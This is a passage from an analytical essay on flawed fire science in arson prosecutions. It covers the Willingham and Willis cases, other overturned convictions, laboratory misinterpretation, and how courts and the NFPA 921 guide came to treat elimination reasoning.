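The aluminium strip across the front doorway had melted. Vasquez testified that aluminium melts at 1,200 °F (650 °C), that a wood fire does not exceed 800 °F (430 °C), and that only an accelerant could explain the difference. His figure for wood was far too low. Carpenter and colleagues, the Innocence Project's panel, put average temperatures in ordinary room fires at 1,000 to 2,000 °F (540 to 1,090 °C). Scientists had been able to calculate for more than a century that a wood fire with plenty of air burns at nearly the same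 temperature as petrol.

The wood beneath the aluminium threshold strip had charred. Fogg thought flames should not have been able to reach it, so he concluded that a liquid had run under the metal and burned. The panel replied that too little air gets under a threshold for a liquid to burn there. Aluminium conducts heat well, so flames coming out of the doorway could have heated the strip from above and charred the wood without setting it alight.

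Vasquez also told the jury that the bedsprings had burned from underneath, and he listed the fire under the bed as a sign of arson. But fire can get under furniture once a whole room is burning. The US Fire Administration let a test room burn for a couple of minutes after flashover, without any added liquid, and the fire damaged the floor under the bed. Foam dripping from a burning mattress can also carry fire under a bed, but it may not have done so here, since Fogg's report mentions the remains of cotton mattresses.

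The claim most likely to persuade a jury was that the fire had started separately in the bedroom, the hallway and the porch. Accidental fires rarely have several origins, and Vasquez said that separate origins with no path between them meant a person had lit each one. The panel watched a 52-minute video of the house and saw that all the burnt areas joined up. A bedroom fire that spread into the hall and out of the front door would leave damage in all three places. The panel added that even if there had been three pools of liquid, they would have been close enough for vapour to carry the flame from one to the next. Fogg's report also described marks connecting the bedroom, the hallway and the porch. He and Vasquez therefore disagreed about whether the marks were connected, but both took them as evidence of arson.

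Vasquez said the floor had been hotter than the ceiling, which he called "backwards", and that only an accelerant could have caused this. He inferred temperature from damage, but the bedroom's gypsum walls and ceiling resisted fire much better than its wood and tile floor.

He called the broken windows his "first incendiary indicator" because he thought a normal fire would not have burst out through them and the door. Willingham had told investigators that he broke the front windows with a pool cue, and neighbours saw him break one. Ordinary fires also break windows, because the exposed part of the glass heats up faster than the rest. A 1977 Harvard experiment studied this effect.

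Vasquez's report added two more signs. He took fine cracks in the window glass to mean a fast, hot fire, but hot glass cracks this way when water from a hose suddenly cools it. He attributed a brown stain on the concrete porch to burning accelerant, although nobody tested the concrete. The family had a barbecue grill on the porch, and Fogg agreed that an accident with it could have left the stain.

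The laboratory found an ignitable liquid in one sample, from the wood at the front door. In their reports, Vasquez called it kerosene and Fogg called it a medium petroleum distillate. In a draft report, the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2010) found no basis for challenging the analysis, which it said confirmed "a liquid accelerant" under the threshold. But two fire-damaged containers of charcoal lighter fluid had been on the porch. Somebody could have spilled some fluid while lighting the grill, or the containers could have leaked during the fire. A positive sample was therefore likely whether or not anyone had committed arson.

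These indicators failed for different reasons. The argument from the melted aluminium relied on a false temperature, and the argument from the windows did not account for the man who had broken them. The floor marks are harder to dismiss entirely, because a poured liquid can leave such marks. The Texas Forensic Science Commission noted that many of the indicators appear in real arson cases. But they could not help the jury, because any bedroom fire that reached flashover would have been about as likely to leave them, whatever its cause.

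### Using the marks to call the survivor a liar

Vasquez counted "more than 20 indications of incendiarism" in his report, although flashover alone would explain most of them. He then compared them with Willingham's account and called it "pure fabrication". He told the jury, "He just talked and he talked and all he did was lie."

Vasquez inferred from the marks that burning liquid had covered the hallway and the porch. He reasoned that nobody could have walked out through it without serious burns to the legs and feet. Willingham had walked out with singed hair, a two-inch burn on his shoulder and minor burns to his hand and face. Vasquez concluded that Willingham must have lit the liquid on his way out, and that his story of searching for the twins was false. Vasquez also said the injuries were self-inflicted.

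The rest of the argument depends on its first step, the claim that liquid burned in the hallway. If none did, a man who left before the fire spread there would also have had no burns on his legs. Willingham's unburnt legs count against someone else having set the hallway alight before he passed through it, but they do not help a jury decide whether he lit the fire behind him or escaped a fire he had not set.

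The Willis investigators used almost the same argument. Willis was barefoot and had no burns, and Dailey reasoned that if he had been asleep on the couch when somebody lit the liquid, he would have died there. That is a good reason to doubt that another person poured liquid around a sleeping Willis, but no reason to doubt that he woke up in an accidental fire. Dailey had already excluded an accident because of the marks on the floor.

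A survivor's account can be a useful test of a theory about a fire. Willingham's account conflicted with Vasquez's theory, but Vasquez treated the conflict as evidence only against Willingham. He could have checked who was right against neighbours' statements to police and fire officials, but he did not know about these statements when he testified. The first of the neighbours to see the house reported smoke coming from the front door, unbroken windows and no visible flames, when Willingham was already outside. Beyler considered the statements enough to refute the theory that liquid had burned on the porch and in the hallway.

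The neighbours did not support Willingham on every point. One saw low flames on the porch, but only after the fire had grown. Another thought there was so little smoke and flame at first that Willingham could have gone back in for the children. Several saw him move his car away from the house. Their statements fit a fire that began in the bedroom and spread outwards, but they do not show what started it.

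Vasquez told the jury, "The fire tells a story. I am just the interpreter." Beyler thought this sounded more like a mystic than a scientist. Thomas Wood, a Houston fire investigator, told the commission that instructors at training seminars had commonly used such language, and other investigators recalled learning the phrases word for word. Vasquez also inferred Willingham's state of mind from the damage, describing the blaze as "a spur-of-the-moment fire" that Willingham had set to kill his children. The defence did not object to the question about his state of mind.

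### What the reviewers concluded

The fire scientist Gerald Hurst reviewed the Willingham evidence in early 2004. On 13 February, four days before the execution date, Willingham's side faxed the state's parole board and the governor's office an affidavit challenging the fire science. The execution went ahead. That year the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals also rejected a petition that included a statement disputing the fire investigation, ruling that it did not meet the legal requirements for newly discovered evidence of innocence.

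Willis petitioned a federal court over the antipsychotic drugs that the state had given him against his will, the quality of his defence lawyers, and evidence that prosecutors had withheld, rather than over the fire evidence. A judge ruled in his favour in August 2004. The local prosecutor, Ori White, then had to decide whether to try Willis again, and he ordered a review of the fire evidence. He dropped the case, and Texas later exonerated Willis on the ground of actual innocence. The fire evidence against Willis was no weaker than the evidence against Willingham, but in Willis's case a prosecutor had to re-examine it.

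In 2006 Carpenter and colleagues examined the testimony from both trials and concluded that every indicator the state's witnesses had relied on was invalid. They also stated that neither fire was incendiary, which their evidence does not establish. Accidental fires routinely leave such marks, as they had shown, but so would an arsonist who lit a bed with a match and let the room reach flashover. The panel's rule for floor patterns has a similar weakness, because it requires an investigator to attribute a pattern to radiant heat if no laboratory has found a liquid. A safer rule would be to call the cause of the pattern unknown.

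Beyler reached a narrower conclusion in 2009, writing that "a finding of arson could not be sustained" in either case, whether by the standards of NFPA 921 or by those of 1980s textbooks. He did not say how either fire had started. At a hearing in January 2011, he testified that the original investigation had not proved arson to be the only possible cause, according to the Innocence Project's *Arson Experts Say Texas Fire Investigation Was Faulty* (2011). Others stated his findings more strongly, including the ACLU's *Innocent Man May Have Been Executed Based on Faulty Science* (2009), which said he had found that the Willingham fire "was not arson".

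The reviewers disagreed about how much the investigators should have known. Beyler listed books and articles that already warned against identifying liquids from floor marks, and The Austin Chronicle counted nearly a dozen experts who thought the state's work outdated even by 1991 standards. John DeHaan, who had helped to run the Lime Street test burns, told the commission that investigators of the time often considered such marks "nearly proof alone" of an accelerant. One reason appears in a textbook that Beyler himself cites, where DeHaan wrote in 1983 that certain marks on floor tiles were not absolute proof of a flammable liquid but were "certainly a very strong indicator". The dispute bears on whether the investigators were negligent, but not on how the fires started.

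The Texas Forensic Science Commission published its final report in April 2011. It agreed with DeHaan that investigators in the early 1990s had no uniform standard of practice, and it explained what else could cause the main indicators. The commission made no finding of negligence or misconduct because it was waiting for the state's attorney general to decide whether it had the authority to make one. It also said the report was not a comment on anyone's guilt or innocence. Its 17 recommendations included a hearing on the reliability of the fire science in every arson case and a duty to tell the parties when new science undermines old testimony. Neither the state fire marshal's office nor the Corsicana fire department had told judges or prosecutors about the change in standards between 1991 and 2004.

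### The rest of the case against Willingham

The state fire marshal's office rejected the criticism, writing to the commission in August 2010, "We stand by the original investigator's report and conclusions." The commissioners thought this position untenable after twenty years of research. Ed Salazar, the assistant state fire marshal, told FireRescue1 that any review of a fire would involve some subjective analysis and that experts would always argue. That may be true, but it is a poor defence of testifying to a jury that the fire does not lie.

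According to the Death Penalty Information Center, prosecutors came to agree that the arson evidence was seriously flawed but still argued that other evidence pointed to Willingham's guilt, especially the testimony of Johnny Webb. Webb, a prisoner facing a long sentence for robbery, told the jury that Willingham had confessed to him. The lead prosecutor, John Jackson, asked him in court whether anyone had promised him a lighter sentence or another benefit, and Webb said no.

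Webb withdrew the story in 2000. In 2014, he said in taped interviews that he had lied in return for favourable treatment from Jackson (Boghani, 2014, *New Report Raises Questions About Guilt of Executed Texas Man*). According to PBS's *Texas Bar Charges Willingham Prosecutor With Misconduct*, Webb also said that Jackson had convinced him Willingham was guilty and told him, "Your story doesn't have to match exactly."

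Some documents support the claim of a deal. The Marshall Project (2015), a criminal justice news organisation, published a 1996 letter in which Webb urged Jackson to keep a promise to downgrade Webb's conviction. Within days, Jackson obtained a court order that changed the record of the conviction and made Webb immediately eligible for parole. The Texas Tribune (2015) reports that Webb also received thousands of dollars from a wealthy local businessman. Webb said the money came at the request of Jackson and other officials, while Jackson said it "had no connection" to the testimony. The State Bar of Texas accused Jackson of hiding evidence favourable to Willingham, but a jury cleared him of misconduct in 2017.

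Webb might have told the truth at the trial even if there was a deal. But a prisoner who expects a benefit has a reason to report a confession whether or not he heard one, so his report is weak evidence that there was a confession. Webb's later statements are not much better evidence that there was none. The ABA Journal's *Innocence Project seeks ethics probe of prosecutor in Willingham case* notes that he has given different accounts of whether his testimony was true.

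The police file also contained interviews in which about 40 people who knew Willingham described his arrests, his past and his troubled marriage. These accounts may have made it easier for jurors to believe that he would kill his children, but they could not show whether the fire was an accident. If the jurors had not already accepted that somebody poured a liquid on the floor, they would have been left with Willingham's bad reputation, Webb's testimony and some neighbours' dislike of how he behaved at the fire.

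### Bad evidence, an accident and innocence

The indicators were worthless, but that does not prove that the fire was an accident or that Willingham was innocent. Writers on the case often conflate these three claims. If the fire was an accident, he was innocent. He could also have been innocent if it was arson, since the family had lost the key to the front door and left it unlocked, and Vasquez agreed that a stranger could have come in and started the fire.

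The evidence for the first claim is very strong. The indicators could not distinguish a fire with poured liquid from any other fire that had filled those rooms, and the one positive laboratory sample had an ordinary explanation. Reviewers for the Innocence Project and for the state of Texas agreed on this, and the prosecutors eventually did too.

Nobody has proved the fire was an accident. No reviewer identified what started it, and it is probably too late to find out. The investigators, Vasquez and Fogg, shovelled the debris out of the rooms, and neither man's report or testimony mentions examining the ceiling fan or any electrical appliance in the bedroom. Vasquez ruled out the space heaters because they were switched off, but he arrived four days after the fire. Willingham said he had heard electrical popping and that squirrels had been living in the attic. Police had collected several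 cigarette lighters from the house, and both Vasquez and Fogg admitted they could not rule out a child playing with one. Photographs and records that might have helped no longer exist.

An accident is still the more likely explanation. The US Fire Administration counts only about one residential fire in twenty as intentional, and without the indicators there is little evidence to raise that figure. A fire that kills three children while the only adult escapes is unusual, so the probability of arson could be well above 5 percent. Bringing it near the level that a criminal conviction requires would take much better evidence than Webb's testimony.

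Willingham was therefore probably innocent, but this is unproven. It depends almost entirely on whether the fire was an accident, because he was the most likely culprit if anyone set it. A court could have spared him without settling that question, because the prosecution had to prove that there was a crime and its evidence of one was worthless. The same is true of Willis, whom Texas declared actually innocent although nobody has established how the fire in Iraan began.

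## Other overturned arson convictions

Willis is one of many people in the United States whose arson convictions have been overturned. The fullest count comes from the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of people officially cleared after a conviction, going back to 1989. Chmura and Medwed (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Debris*, searched it for "arson" in January 2026 and found 97 cases. The figure is approximate because the search may also have picked up cases in which arson was a side issue.

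The Innocence Center, a US group that represents prisoners who say they are innocent, cites 2023 Registry figures showing that about 85 of the 3,459 exonerations then listed, or 2.5 percent, were for arson. False or misleading fire investigations had caused more than half of those wrongful convictions. Bieber's *Anatomy of a Wrongful Arson Conviction* covers an earlier period, when only 29 arson exonerations were known. In 10 of them, somebody had committed arson but the wrong person went to prison. In the other 19, investigators had declared a fire to be arson when it was accidental, natural or of unknown cause.

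### What the count leaves out

People can leave prison without being exonerated. JoAnn Parks was convicted of killing her three children in a 1989 fire, and California's courts rejected her claim that the conviction rested on outdated science. The governor later commuted her sentence and she was paroled, but her conviction stands. Greg Brown of Pennsylvania won a new trial, then took a plea deal for time served that let him maintain his innocence. Chmura and Medwed count him as an exoneree, but a stricter definition would exclude him. Willingham is not in the count because no court has cleared him.

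Nobody can calculate an error rate from these numbers. A wrongful conviction is usually discovered only if the prisoner finds a lawyer, the lawyer finds a new expert, and the expert's report persuades a judge or prosecutor. The number of people convicted of arson based on fire evidence is also unknown. The FBI's figures include more than 33,000 reported arsons in 2019, but many reported arsons never lead to a conviction.

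More than half of the overturned arson convictions involved bad fire evidence, but among all convictions based on such evidence, the share that were wrong could be much higher or much lower.

As in Willingham's case, discrediting the evidence of arson does not prove that the fire was an accident. Bieber compares his arson cases with those in which DNA clears a prisoner, and admits that none of the arson cases "enjoy the certainty of absolute innocence". In three of the 17 overturned convictions that Chmura and Medwed studied, later investigation suggested that somebody may have set the fire.

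### A fast fire and a laboratory error

In the 1980s a Michigan court sentenced David Gavitt to life in prison for setting a house fire that killed his wife and two daughters. Neighbours had restrained him from going back into the burning house. Investigators assumed that a fire could spread so quickly only if somebody had set it, and a laboratory reported petrol in a sample of the carpet. The two findings seemed to support each other, since petrol would explain the speed of the fire.

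Both were mistaken, because a fire that reaches flashover can spread that fast without petrol, and the laboratory had misidentified what was in the carpet. Michigan freed Gavitt in June 2012. Frontline's *New Fire Science Helps Overturn Michigan Man’s Murder Conviction* (2012) describes the new evidence as proof of an accident, but in the affidavit it quotes, Lentini says only that there was "not one shred of credible evidence" of a deliberate fire.

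Gavitt's case shows that the usual remedy for misread burn patterns, sending samples to a laboratory, can also fail. An investigator who doubted that the fire's speed was evidence of petrol, and waited for the laboratory's result, would still have concluded that there was petrol on the floor. Because a laboratory report of petrol is normally much stronger evidence than a burn mark, an error in the report does more damage.

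### Two burnt areas in one corridor

In December 1970, a fire at the Pioneer Hotel in Tucson, Arizona, killed 29 people. Louis Taylor, a Black 16-year-old, had gone there to try to get into a company's Christmas party, according to the Innocence Project's *Other Disputed Arson Cases* (2014). Police arrested him and claimed he had lit the fire as a distraction so he could burgle the rooms. An all-white jury convicted him.

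Investigators examined the building ten days after the fire, when Taylor was already under arrest. They reported "two separate and distinct points of origin" in the fourth-floor corridor and found nothing that could have started a fire there by accident. Like the Willingham investigators, they took separate origins as a sign of arson.

An Innocence Project committee later reviewed the evidence. It found that the corridor had burned well past flashover and that continuous damage connected the two areas. Airflow to a single fire could have caused the severe burning in both. Bieber writes that the damage was "clearly the result of a single area of origin", which goes too far, because two fires that grew together could also leave continuous damage. But the investigators' argument depended on the false premise that the areas were separate.

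In April 2013 Taylor pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and left prison after 42 years. The plea is weak evidence that he lit the fire, because an innocent man imprisoned that long would also have had a strong reason to accept immediate release.

### What went wrong in 27 cases

Bieber looked for common mistakes in 27 cases, including Taylor's, using sentinel-event analysis, a method from medicine and aviation. Reviewers start from an unexpected event that did serious harm, such as an operation on the wrong knee, and trace the errors that led to it without trying to assign blame. In hospitals, they have usually found several small errors by different people, and many of those errors recur elsewhere.

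Bieber's cases comprised 19 exonerations, seven prosecutions that ended in dropped charges or an acquittal, and Willingham's execution. Many involved more than one of these problems:

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Concluding that a fire was arson by ruling out other causes, known as negative corpus | Virtually all |
| Treating burn patterns as signs of a liquid without laboratory confirmation | At least 11 |
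| Choosing the wrong origin, or finding several origins where there was one | 7 |
| Ruling out electrical equipment without adequate support | At least 7 |
| Relying on a dog or a gas detector without laboratory confirmation | 6 |

The case of James Hebshie, a Massachusetts shopkeeper, shows how a dog's reaction can mislead. A state trooper decided the fire had started in a wall of Hebshie's shop, and a handler took a dog named Billy to that spot and nowhere else in the building. Billy gave the signal he had been trained to give when he smelled an ignitable liquid. The signal would have been better evidence if Billy had first walked through other burnt parts of the building without reacting. A defence expert later concluded that the fire had started in the basement, which the trooper had never examined.

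Bieber also found that investigators often knew things about a suspect that had no bearing on how the fire began. In 1997 a fire in Modesto, California, killed a mother and two children in a house owned by George Souliotes. Before examining the inside properly, the investigator noticed a "For Sale" sign and telephoned his brother-in-law, an estate agent. The investigator came to believe, wrongly, that the house was in foreclosure. This gave him a suspect with a financial motive but no information about where the fire had started.

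The risk is greater when one person examines the scene and also pursues the suspect. Phoenix trained its fire investigators to interrogate people and make arrests, and the proportion of arson cases they closed rose from 22 percent in 2007 to 65 percent in 2010. Either better detective work or more accusations against innocent people would produce such a rise. In May 2009 one investigator built arson cases against two people within a week, and prosecutors later dropped both cases. One of the accused had spent 16 months in jail awaiting trial. Bieber recommends that whoever decides how a fire started should take no part in the criminal investigation.

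Bieber's review has no comparison group, which is its main weakness. If investigators use negative corpus in nearly every arson case, it will turn up in nearly every mistaken one, even if it never causes a mistake. To show that it makes mistakes more likely, a researcher would also need to know how often investigators use it when they correctly identify arson. Bieber also judged the cases knowing how they had ended. He recommends that anyone who re-examines a fire should not know the earlier conclusions, and a similar precaution would have improved his study.

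### When the laboratory is right

Even a correct laboratory result can contribute to a wrongful conviction. Chmura, a former police laboratory analyst, and Medwed, a law professor, found 17 overturned arson convictions in which a laboratory had reported an ignitable liquid and someone later challenged that evidence. In five, including Gavitt's, the liquid was probably never there. In ten, the reported chemical was probably present, but for a reason that did not incriminate the defendant. The remaining two involved both kinds of mistake.

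Analysts usually test debris with two linked instruments. A gas chromatograph separates the chemicals in a sample, and a mass spectrometer breaks each one into fragments whose pattern helps identify it. These tests can show that a chemical is present, but it may have come from several sources. It may have been in the material before the fire, like toluene used in manufacturing a pair of jeans. The fire may have produced it, since heating PVC pipe releases compounds like those in some ignitable liquids. Or it may have come from a liquid that was in the room for an ordinary reason. The analyst can conclude from the chemical that somebody poured an ignitable liquid only after ruling out all of these sources.

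Charles Jason Lively's case depended on evidence of toluene. In March 2005, a fire in Iaeger, West Virginia, killed a doctor who used a wheelchair. A deputy fire marshal with ten months' experience took 12 samples from the house, one of which contained toluene. He concluded that somebody had started one fire upstairs with an accelerant and another on a sofa downstairs. A jury convicted Lively, and he received a life sentence. A separate jury acquitted his co-defendant after 28 minutes.

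Sid Bell, who had prosecuted Lively, became uneasy after following the Willingham case. He asked Craig Beyler, who had reviewed that case for Texas, to examine Lively's. Beyler objected that nobody had worked out which product the toluene came from, or whether it had been in the room before the fire. He thought an electrical fault under the upstairs floor had probably caused the fire.

Glen Jackson, a forensic chemist, later agreed that the debris contained toluene. But wood and flooring commonly release toluene when they burn, and further samples of burnt flooring from the house contained it without any sign of an added liquid. If that flooring nearly always produces toluene in a fire, finding it is about equally probable whether or not someone poured an accelerant, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The state did not oppose a new trial, and in September 2020 a court reversed Lively's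 convictions after he had spent 14 years in prison.

Analysts can guard against this mistake by testing a comparison sample, a charred piece of the same material that should contain no added liquid. For a suspect's shoes, the comparison would be a new pair of the same kind. This would have been useful in Souliotes's case. The laboratory had found medium petroleum distillates on his shoes and in the debris, which prosecutors treated as a link between him and the fire, but such distillates are common in flooring and in the glue used in shoes.

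Investigators may also misinterpret the number of positive samples. In Kristine Bunch's Indiana case, several floor samples tested positive for heavy petroleum distillates, and investigators concluded that the fire had several origins. A kerosene heater in the living room could have left the same residue.

Chmura and Medwed call this problem "contextual deficiency", meaning that nobody combined a valid test result with the relevant facts of the case. Their proposal to give analysts more information is compatible with Bieber's proposal to keep information from investigators, because the two concern different information. An analyst needs to know what the floor was made of and what products people kept in the house, but doesn't need to know about the owner's debts.

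The 17 cases do not show how often laboratories or courts make such mistakes, because Chmura and Medwed included only overturned convictions in which the debris evidence was in dispute. They acknowledge that they do not know how many correct convictions relied on similar evidence. Still, in 12 of the 17, at least part of the problem was that a genuine finding was misread, and better chemistry alone would not have prevented that.

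### How courts treat changed science

Every US jurisdiction lets prisoners seek a new trial based on newly discovered evidence. Courts generally require that the defence could not have found the evidence before the trial with reasonable effort. A prisoner whose lawyer could have paid for a comparison test at the time may therefore be denied a new trial, however clear the result is now.

In 2013 Texas passed a law that lets prisoners challenge convictions based on discredited science, and a few other states followed. Under the Texas law, a prisoner must present relevant scientific evidence that is available now but could not have been obtained through reasonable diligence at the time of the trial. Later research on flashover meets that condition more easily than a new test of a floorboard that was available all along. Chmura and Medwed doubt that the floorboard test would qualify, and they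 want such laws to cover valid results that experts misread.

Han Tak Lee was serving life without parole in Pennsylvania, convicted of setting a fire that killed his daughter. He succeeded with the constitutional argument that expert testimony based on unreliable science can make a whole trial fundamentally unfair. This argument does not require a prisoner to prove what caused the fire.

The Death Penalty Information Center's *Arson Science and Investigations* credits a 2012 appeals court decision, *Lee v. Glunt*, with helping to establish a precedent for such challenges, and reports that the court found Lee's trial unfair. The decision did not free him. In August 2014, a federal judge ruled that faulty fire science had led to the conviction, and Lee left prison at 79 after 24 years, as Santa Clara University reported. Lee's case is also one of Chmura and Medwed's ten examples of a correct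 laboratory finding that pointed to the wrong conclusion.

Some prisoners can show that the prosecution hid evidence. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and has a reasonable probability of changing the outcome. Deborah Nicholls used this rule to challenge her 2008 conviction for murdering her three children in a Colorado Springs house fire. Prosecutors had argued that she and her husband soaked the furniture in chemical cleaners to collect insurance money. According to KOAA's *Advocates of Accountability*, they relied on a finding that the debris, the children's pyjamas and the husband's clothing contained xylenes, which they linked to a solvent called Goof Off. Nicholls says that the fire was an accident and that she had lit candles after cleaning the house.

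In 2023 a report surfaced that a state laboratory analyst had written before the trial. A judge ruled in April 2026 that withholding it had violated Nicholls's rights, and he vacated her convictions on 1 August. His ruling concerned the fairness of the trial, not the cause of the fire. In October another judge refused to release her on bond. Pampuro (2026), in *Clocks continues ticking for woman convicted of murdering her children in 2008*, reports that Nicholls must now wait for an appeals court to review the ruling.

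A prisoner has less protection if the state has lost or thrown away the evidence. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, failing to keep samples that might have helped the defence violates the Constitution only if the state acted in bad faith. Careless investigators can therefore make a comparison test impossible without giving the prisoner grounds for a new trial.

Prosecutors' attitudes also matter. Lively's lawyers had Beyler's report in 2012, but a federal judge refused to overturn the conviction. Lively won eight years later, when the state agreed to a new review and did not oppose his request.

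### The case for finality

There are good reasons to make verdicts hard to reopen. If defence lawyers could bring new evidence at any time, they might hold some back and use it only if the jury convicted. Memories fade and witnesses die, so a second trial decades later could be less accurate than the first. At Nicholls's bond hearings, retired fire experts and detectives had to recall work they had done nearly 20 years earlier.

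The original jury also heard the witnesses in person. A jailhouse informant said that Nicholls's husband had confessed to him. The judge who denied Nicholls bond pointed out that the defence had a chance to discredit the informant at the trial, and the jury still convicted her.

Prosecutors in Massachusetts have argued that a conviction can stand without its fire evidence. In 1989 a jury convicted James Carver of setting a 1984 rooming-house fire in Beverly that killed 15 people. A fire investigator testified that blistered char and swirling smoke stains proved somebody had used a flammable liquid, although laboratory tests had found none. Judge Jeffrey Karp overturned the convictions in December 2024 and released Carver two months later, after more than 36 years in custody.

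The prosecutors appealed. *James Carver just wants to live a normal life* (Quemere, 2026) reports that they now concede there is no physical evidence of a flammable liquid, but argue that the evidence of motive, intent and a confession is strong enough without it. Carver was allegedly angry that his former fiancée had dated a man who lived in the building, and a former friend testified that he had confessed to her.

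A confession can be good evidence of arson, especially if it includes details that only the person who lit the fire would know. But the jury heard about this one from a single witness, and Carver's lawyers argue that the fire could not have started the way she described. The alleged motive is weak evidence, because jealousy is common and very few jealous people set fire to buildings.

The arguments about Carver's confession and Nicholls's informant share a weakness. Both juries heard those witnesses alongside scientific evidence of arson that judges have since found unreliable or incomplete. Someone who already believes a fire was deliberate is more likely to believe a witness who names the culprit, so the verdicts do not show that either jury would have believed the witness without the scientific evidence.

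The fact that evidence fades over time is also a weaker reason to reject new fire science than to reject new witnesses. Researchers can burn another furnished room today and learn what flashover would have done to a similar floor in 1984. They cannot recover samples that nobody kept, but that loss can hurt an innocent prisoner's case as much as the prosecution's.

The Massachusetts Appeals Court heard arguments in Carver's case in May 2026 and had not ruled by mid-September. If it upholds Karp's decision, prosecutors can still retry Carver, now 62.

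## Ruling out alternatives and adding up indicators

When a burn mark has several possible causes, investigators can try to identify the actual one by ruling out the others or by looking for more marks that fit the cause they suspect. Either method can work, but Bieber found elimination misused in virtually all of the 27 arson cases he reviewed, and the long list of indicators at the Willingham trial shows that even many marks can add little evidence.

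### Elimination

In an argument by elimination, an investigator starts from the premise that the cause was A, B or C, rules out A and B, and concludes that it was C. The argument is valid, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The weakest premise is usually the first, because it is true only if the list includes the real cause. If the cause was D, the investigator can be right to rule out A and B and still be wrong about C.

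Fire investigators have often considered only two causes, accident and arson. In *The Pitfalls, Perils and Reasoning Fallacies of Determining the Fire Cause*, Smith (2006), a retired fire captain who sat on the NFPA 921 committee, objects that a fire can also be natural or undetermined. Part of his objection is weak, since "undetermined" describes what the investigator knows, not how the fire began. An investigator could also make the list complete by definition, because either somebody set the fire on purpose or nobody did. But to rule out "nobody did", the investigator has to rule out every cable, heater, candle and cigarette that could have started the fire, along with any accidental cause they haven't thought of.

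Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose that arson accounts for 5 percent of comparable fires, and accidents of kinds the investigator does not consider for another 1 or 10 percent. The rest are accidents of kinds on the investigator's list. The search turns up no accidental cause, as it always would after an arson, but it may also miss an accidental cause that was there. The probability of arson is then:

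| Accidents not on the list | If the search misses no listed accident | If it misses 20% | If it misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of fires | 83% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% of fires | 33% | 16% | 8% |

Arson becomes the more probable explanation in only one of the six cases, where the list is nearly complete and the search is perfect. In a room so badly burnt that a search would miss 60 percent of accidental causes, finding none raises the probability of arson from 5 to only 8 percent.

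### Negative corpus

In fire investigation, negative corpus means naming a fire's cause by ruling out others, without positive evidence for the one named. The term comes from *corpus delicti*, Latin for "body of the crime". In CUNY's *The Science of Arson*, Bob Duval, a senior investigator at the NFPA, recalls that this was once accepted practice, and that if investigators found no viable source of ignition, "it had to be arson".

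Smith reports two arguments in its favour. An arsonist can light a fire and leave with the match or lighter, so there is nothing to find. Fire also destroys evidence, so if investigators needed physical proof of the ignition source, they could never identify some arsons. Smith dismisses the second argument as special pleading, because a rule can have unwelcome results and still be right. The argument also works against its proponents, since a fire that can destroy the remains of an arsonist's device can destroy the remains of a faulty heater.

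The point about the match is better. Many arsons would leave no ignition source at the scene, so a missing one is some evidence of arson if an accidental source would probably have survived. Finding nothing is informative after a search that would almost certainly have found something, but it is nearly worthless if the wiring has melted and a crew has shovelled out the debris. Smith therefore goes too far in quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

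Elimination also depends on knowing where the fire started, because investigators consider only the ignition sources in the area of origin. Smith describes a two-storey commercial building whose upper floor had largely burned away. Another investigator had drawn a kidney-shaped area of origin on that floor and called the fire incendiary after ruling out everything inside it. Smith's team found a furnace near the narrowest part of the kidney, just outside the boundary he had drawn. The furnace was too damaged to tell whether it had started the fire. The other investigator had left it off his sketch and later said he did not remember it. In another case, an investigator placed the origin in the middle of a room that had reached flashover, away from the walls, and so did not have to consider the wiring.

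Ruling out alternatives also makes a finding of arson easier to reach when the investigator knows less. An investigator who knows of only five ways a fire can start by accident has fewer to check than one who knows of twenty, and will reach the finding even sooner if they check carelessly.

### How the standard guide came to reject it

The first edition of NFPA 921, in 1992, allowed investigators to name a cause without identifying every part of it, for example if physical evidence established that there was an accelerant. The 1998 edition added guidance on the "process of elimination". By 2004 the guide said that an investigator could occasionally reach a credible conclusion without physical evidence of the ignition source, but only if the origin was "clearly defined", a phrase it did not define. Lentini proposed that an origin is clearly defined only if an untrained person could look at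 the damage and point to the origin without hesitation, a test that few rooms that have burned long past flashover would meet.

In 2011 the committee rejected negative corpus by name. Cozen O'Connor's *Establishing the Cause of a Fire Through the Process of Elimination* (2013) quotes the new wording, which describes the process as "not consistent with the Scientific Method" because it produces hypotheses that nobody can test. If an investigator concludes that an unknown person held an unknown flame to an unknown material, it is hard to say what finding at the scene, other than evidence of an accident, would count against that conclusion. An investigator who believes he has already eliminated every accident has no reason to keep looking for such evidence. In *The Death of Negative Corpus*, Smith (2012) wrote that reliance on the method was still deep-rooted in parts of the profession.

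The committee's 2021 edition, the last before the current one, still calls elimination an integral part of the scientific method, provided that investigators use reliable data to disprove each alternative. If they reject every hypothesis, or cannot choose between two, they must report the cause as undetermined. A narrow exception covers fires whose ignition source is missing, if investigators can infer how the fire began from other facts, such as the presence of a liquid that a laboratory has confirmed and that has no innocent explanation.

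In *State of New Jersey v. Ronal Ordonez-Lima*, Ostrer (2024) applied these rules to a fire that killed two people in Trenton on Christmas Day 2021. The defendant had allegedly argued the evening before with his brother-in-law, who lived in the house. Video showed the defendant alone on the front porch, smoking a cigarette and tossing it towards the street. Seconds after he apparently left, a small light flickered, and flames rose at the base of the front door.

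Detective Anthony Sturchio ruled out discarded cigarettes, machinery, chemicals and electricity, and concluded that somebody had held a flame to "available combustibles", which he could not identify. Vytenis Babrauskas, a fire scientist on the NFPA 921 committee who testified for the defence, explained that a match cannot light a wooden doorsill, just as it cannot light a log. Something easier to burn must have caught fire first, and nobody had evidence of such material on the porch. Electrical wires also ran up both sides of the door. Another investigator had ruled them out by eye, without the laboratory examination that Babrauskas considered necessary. Debris containing petrol turned up on the pavement after firefighters had cleared the house, but Sturchio admitted that he did not know where it came from.

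Ostrer barred Sturchio from telling the jury that the fire was incendiary but let him testify about where it began. Testimony that a man was standing at a door seconds before it caught fire is still strong evidence, and a jury can weigh it without an expert. In a footnote, Ostrer mentions a Minnesota case in which the court excluded an expert's opinion because jurors who had heard that the expert found no accidental cause could decide for themselves whether somebody had set the fire.

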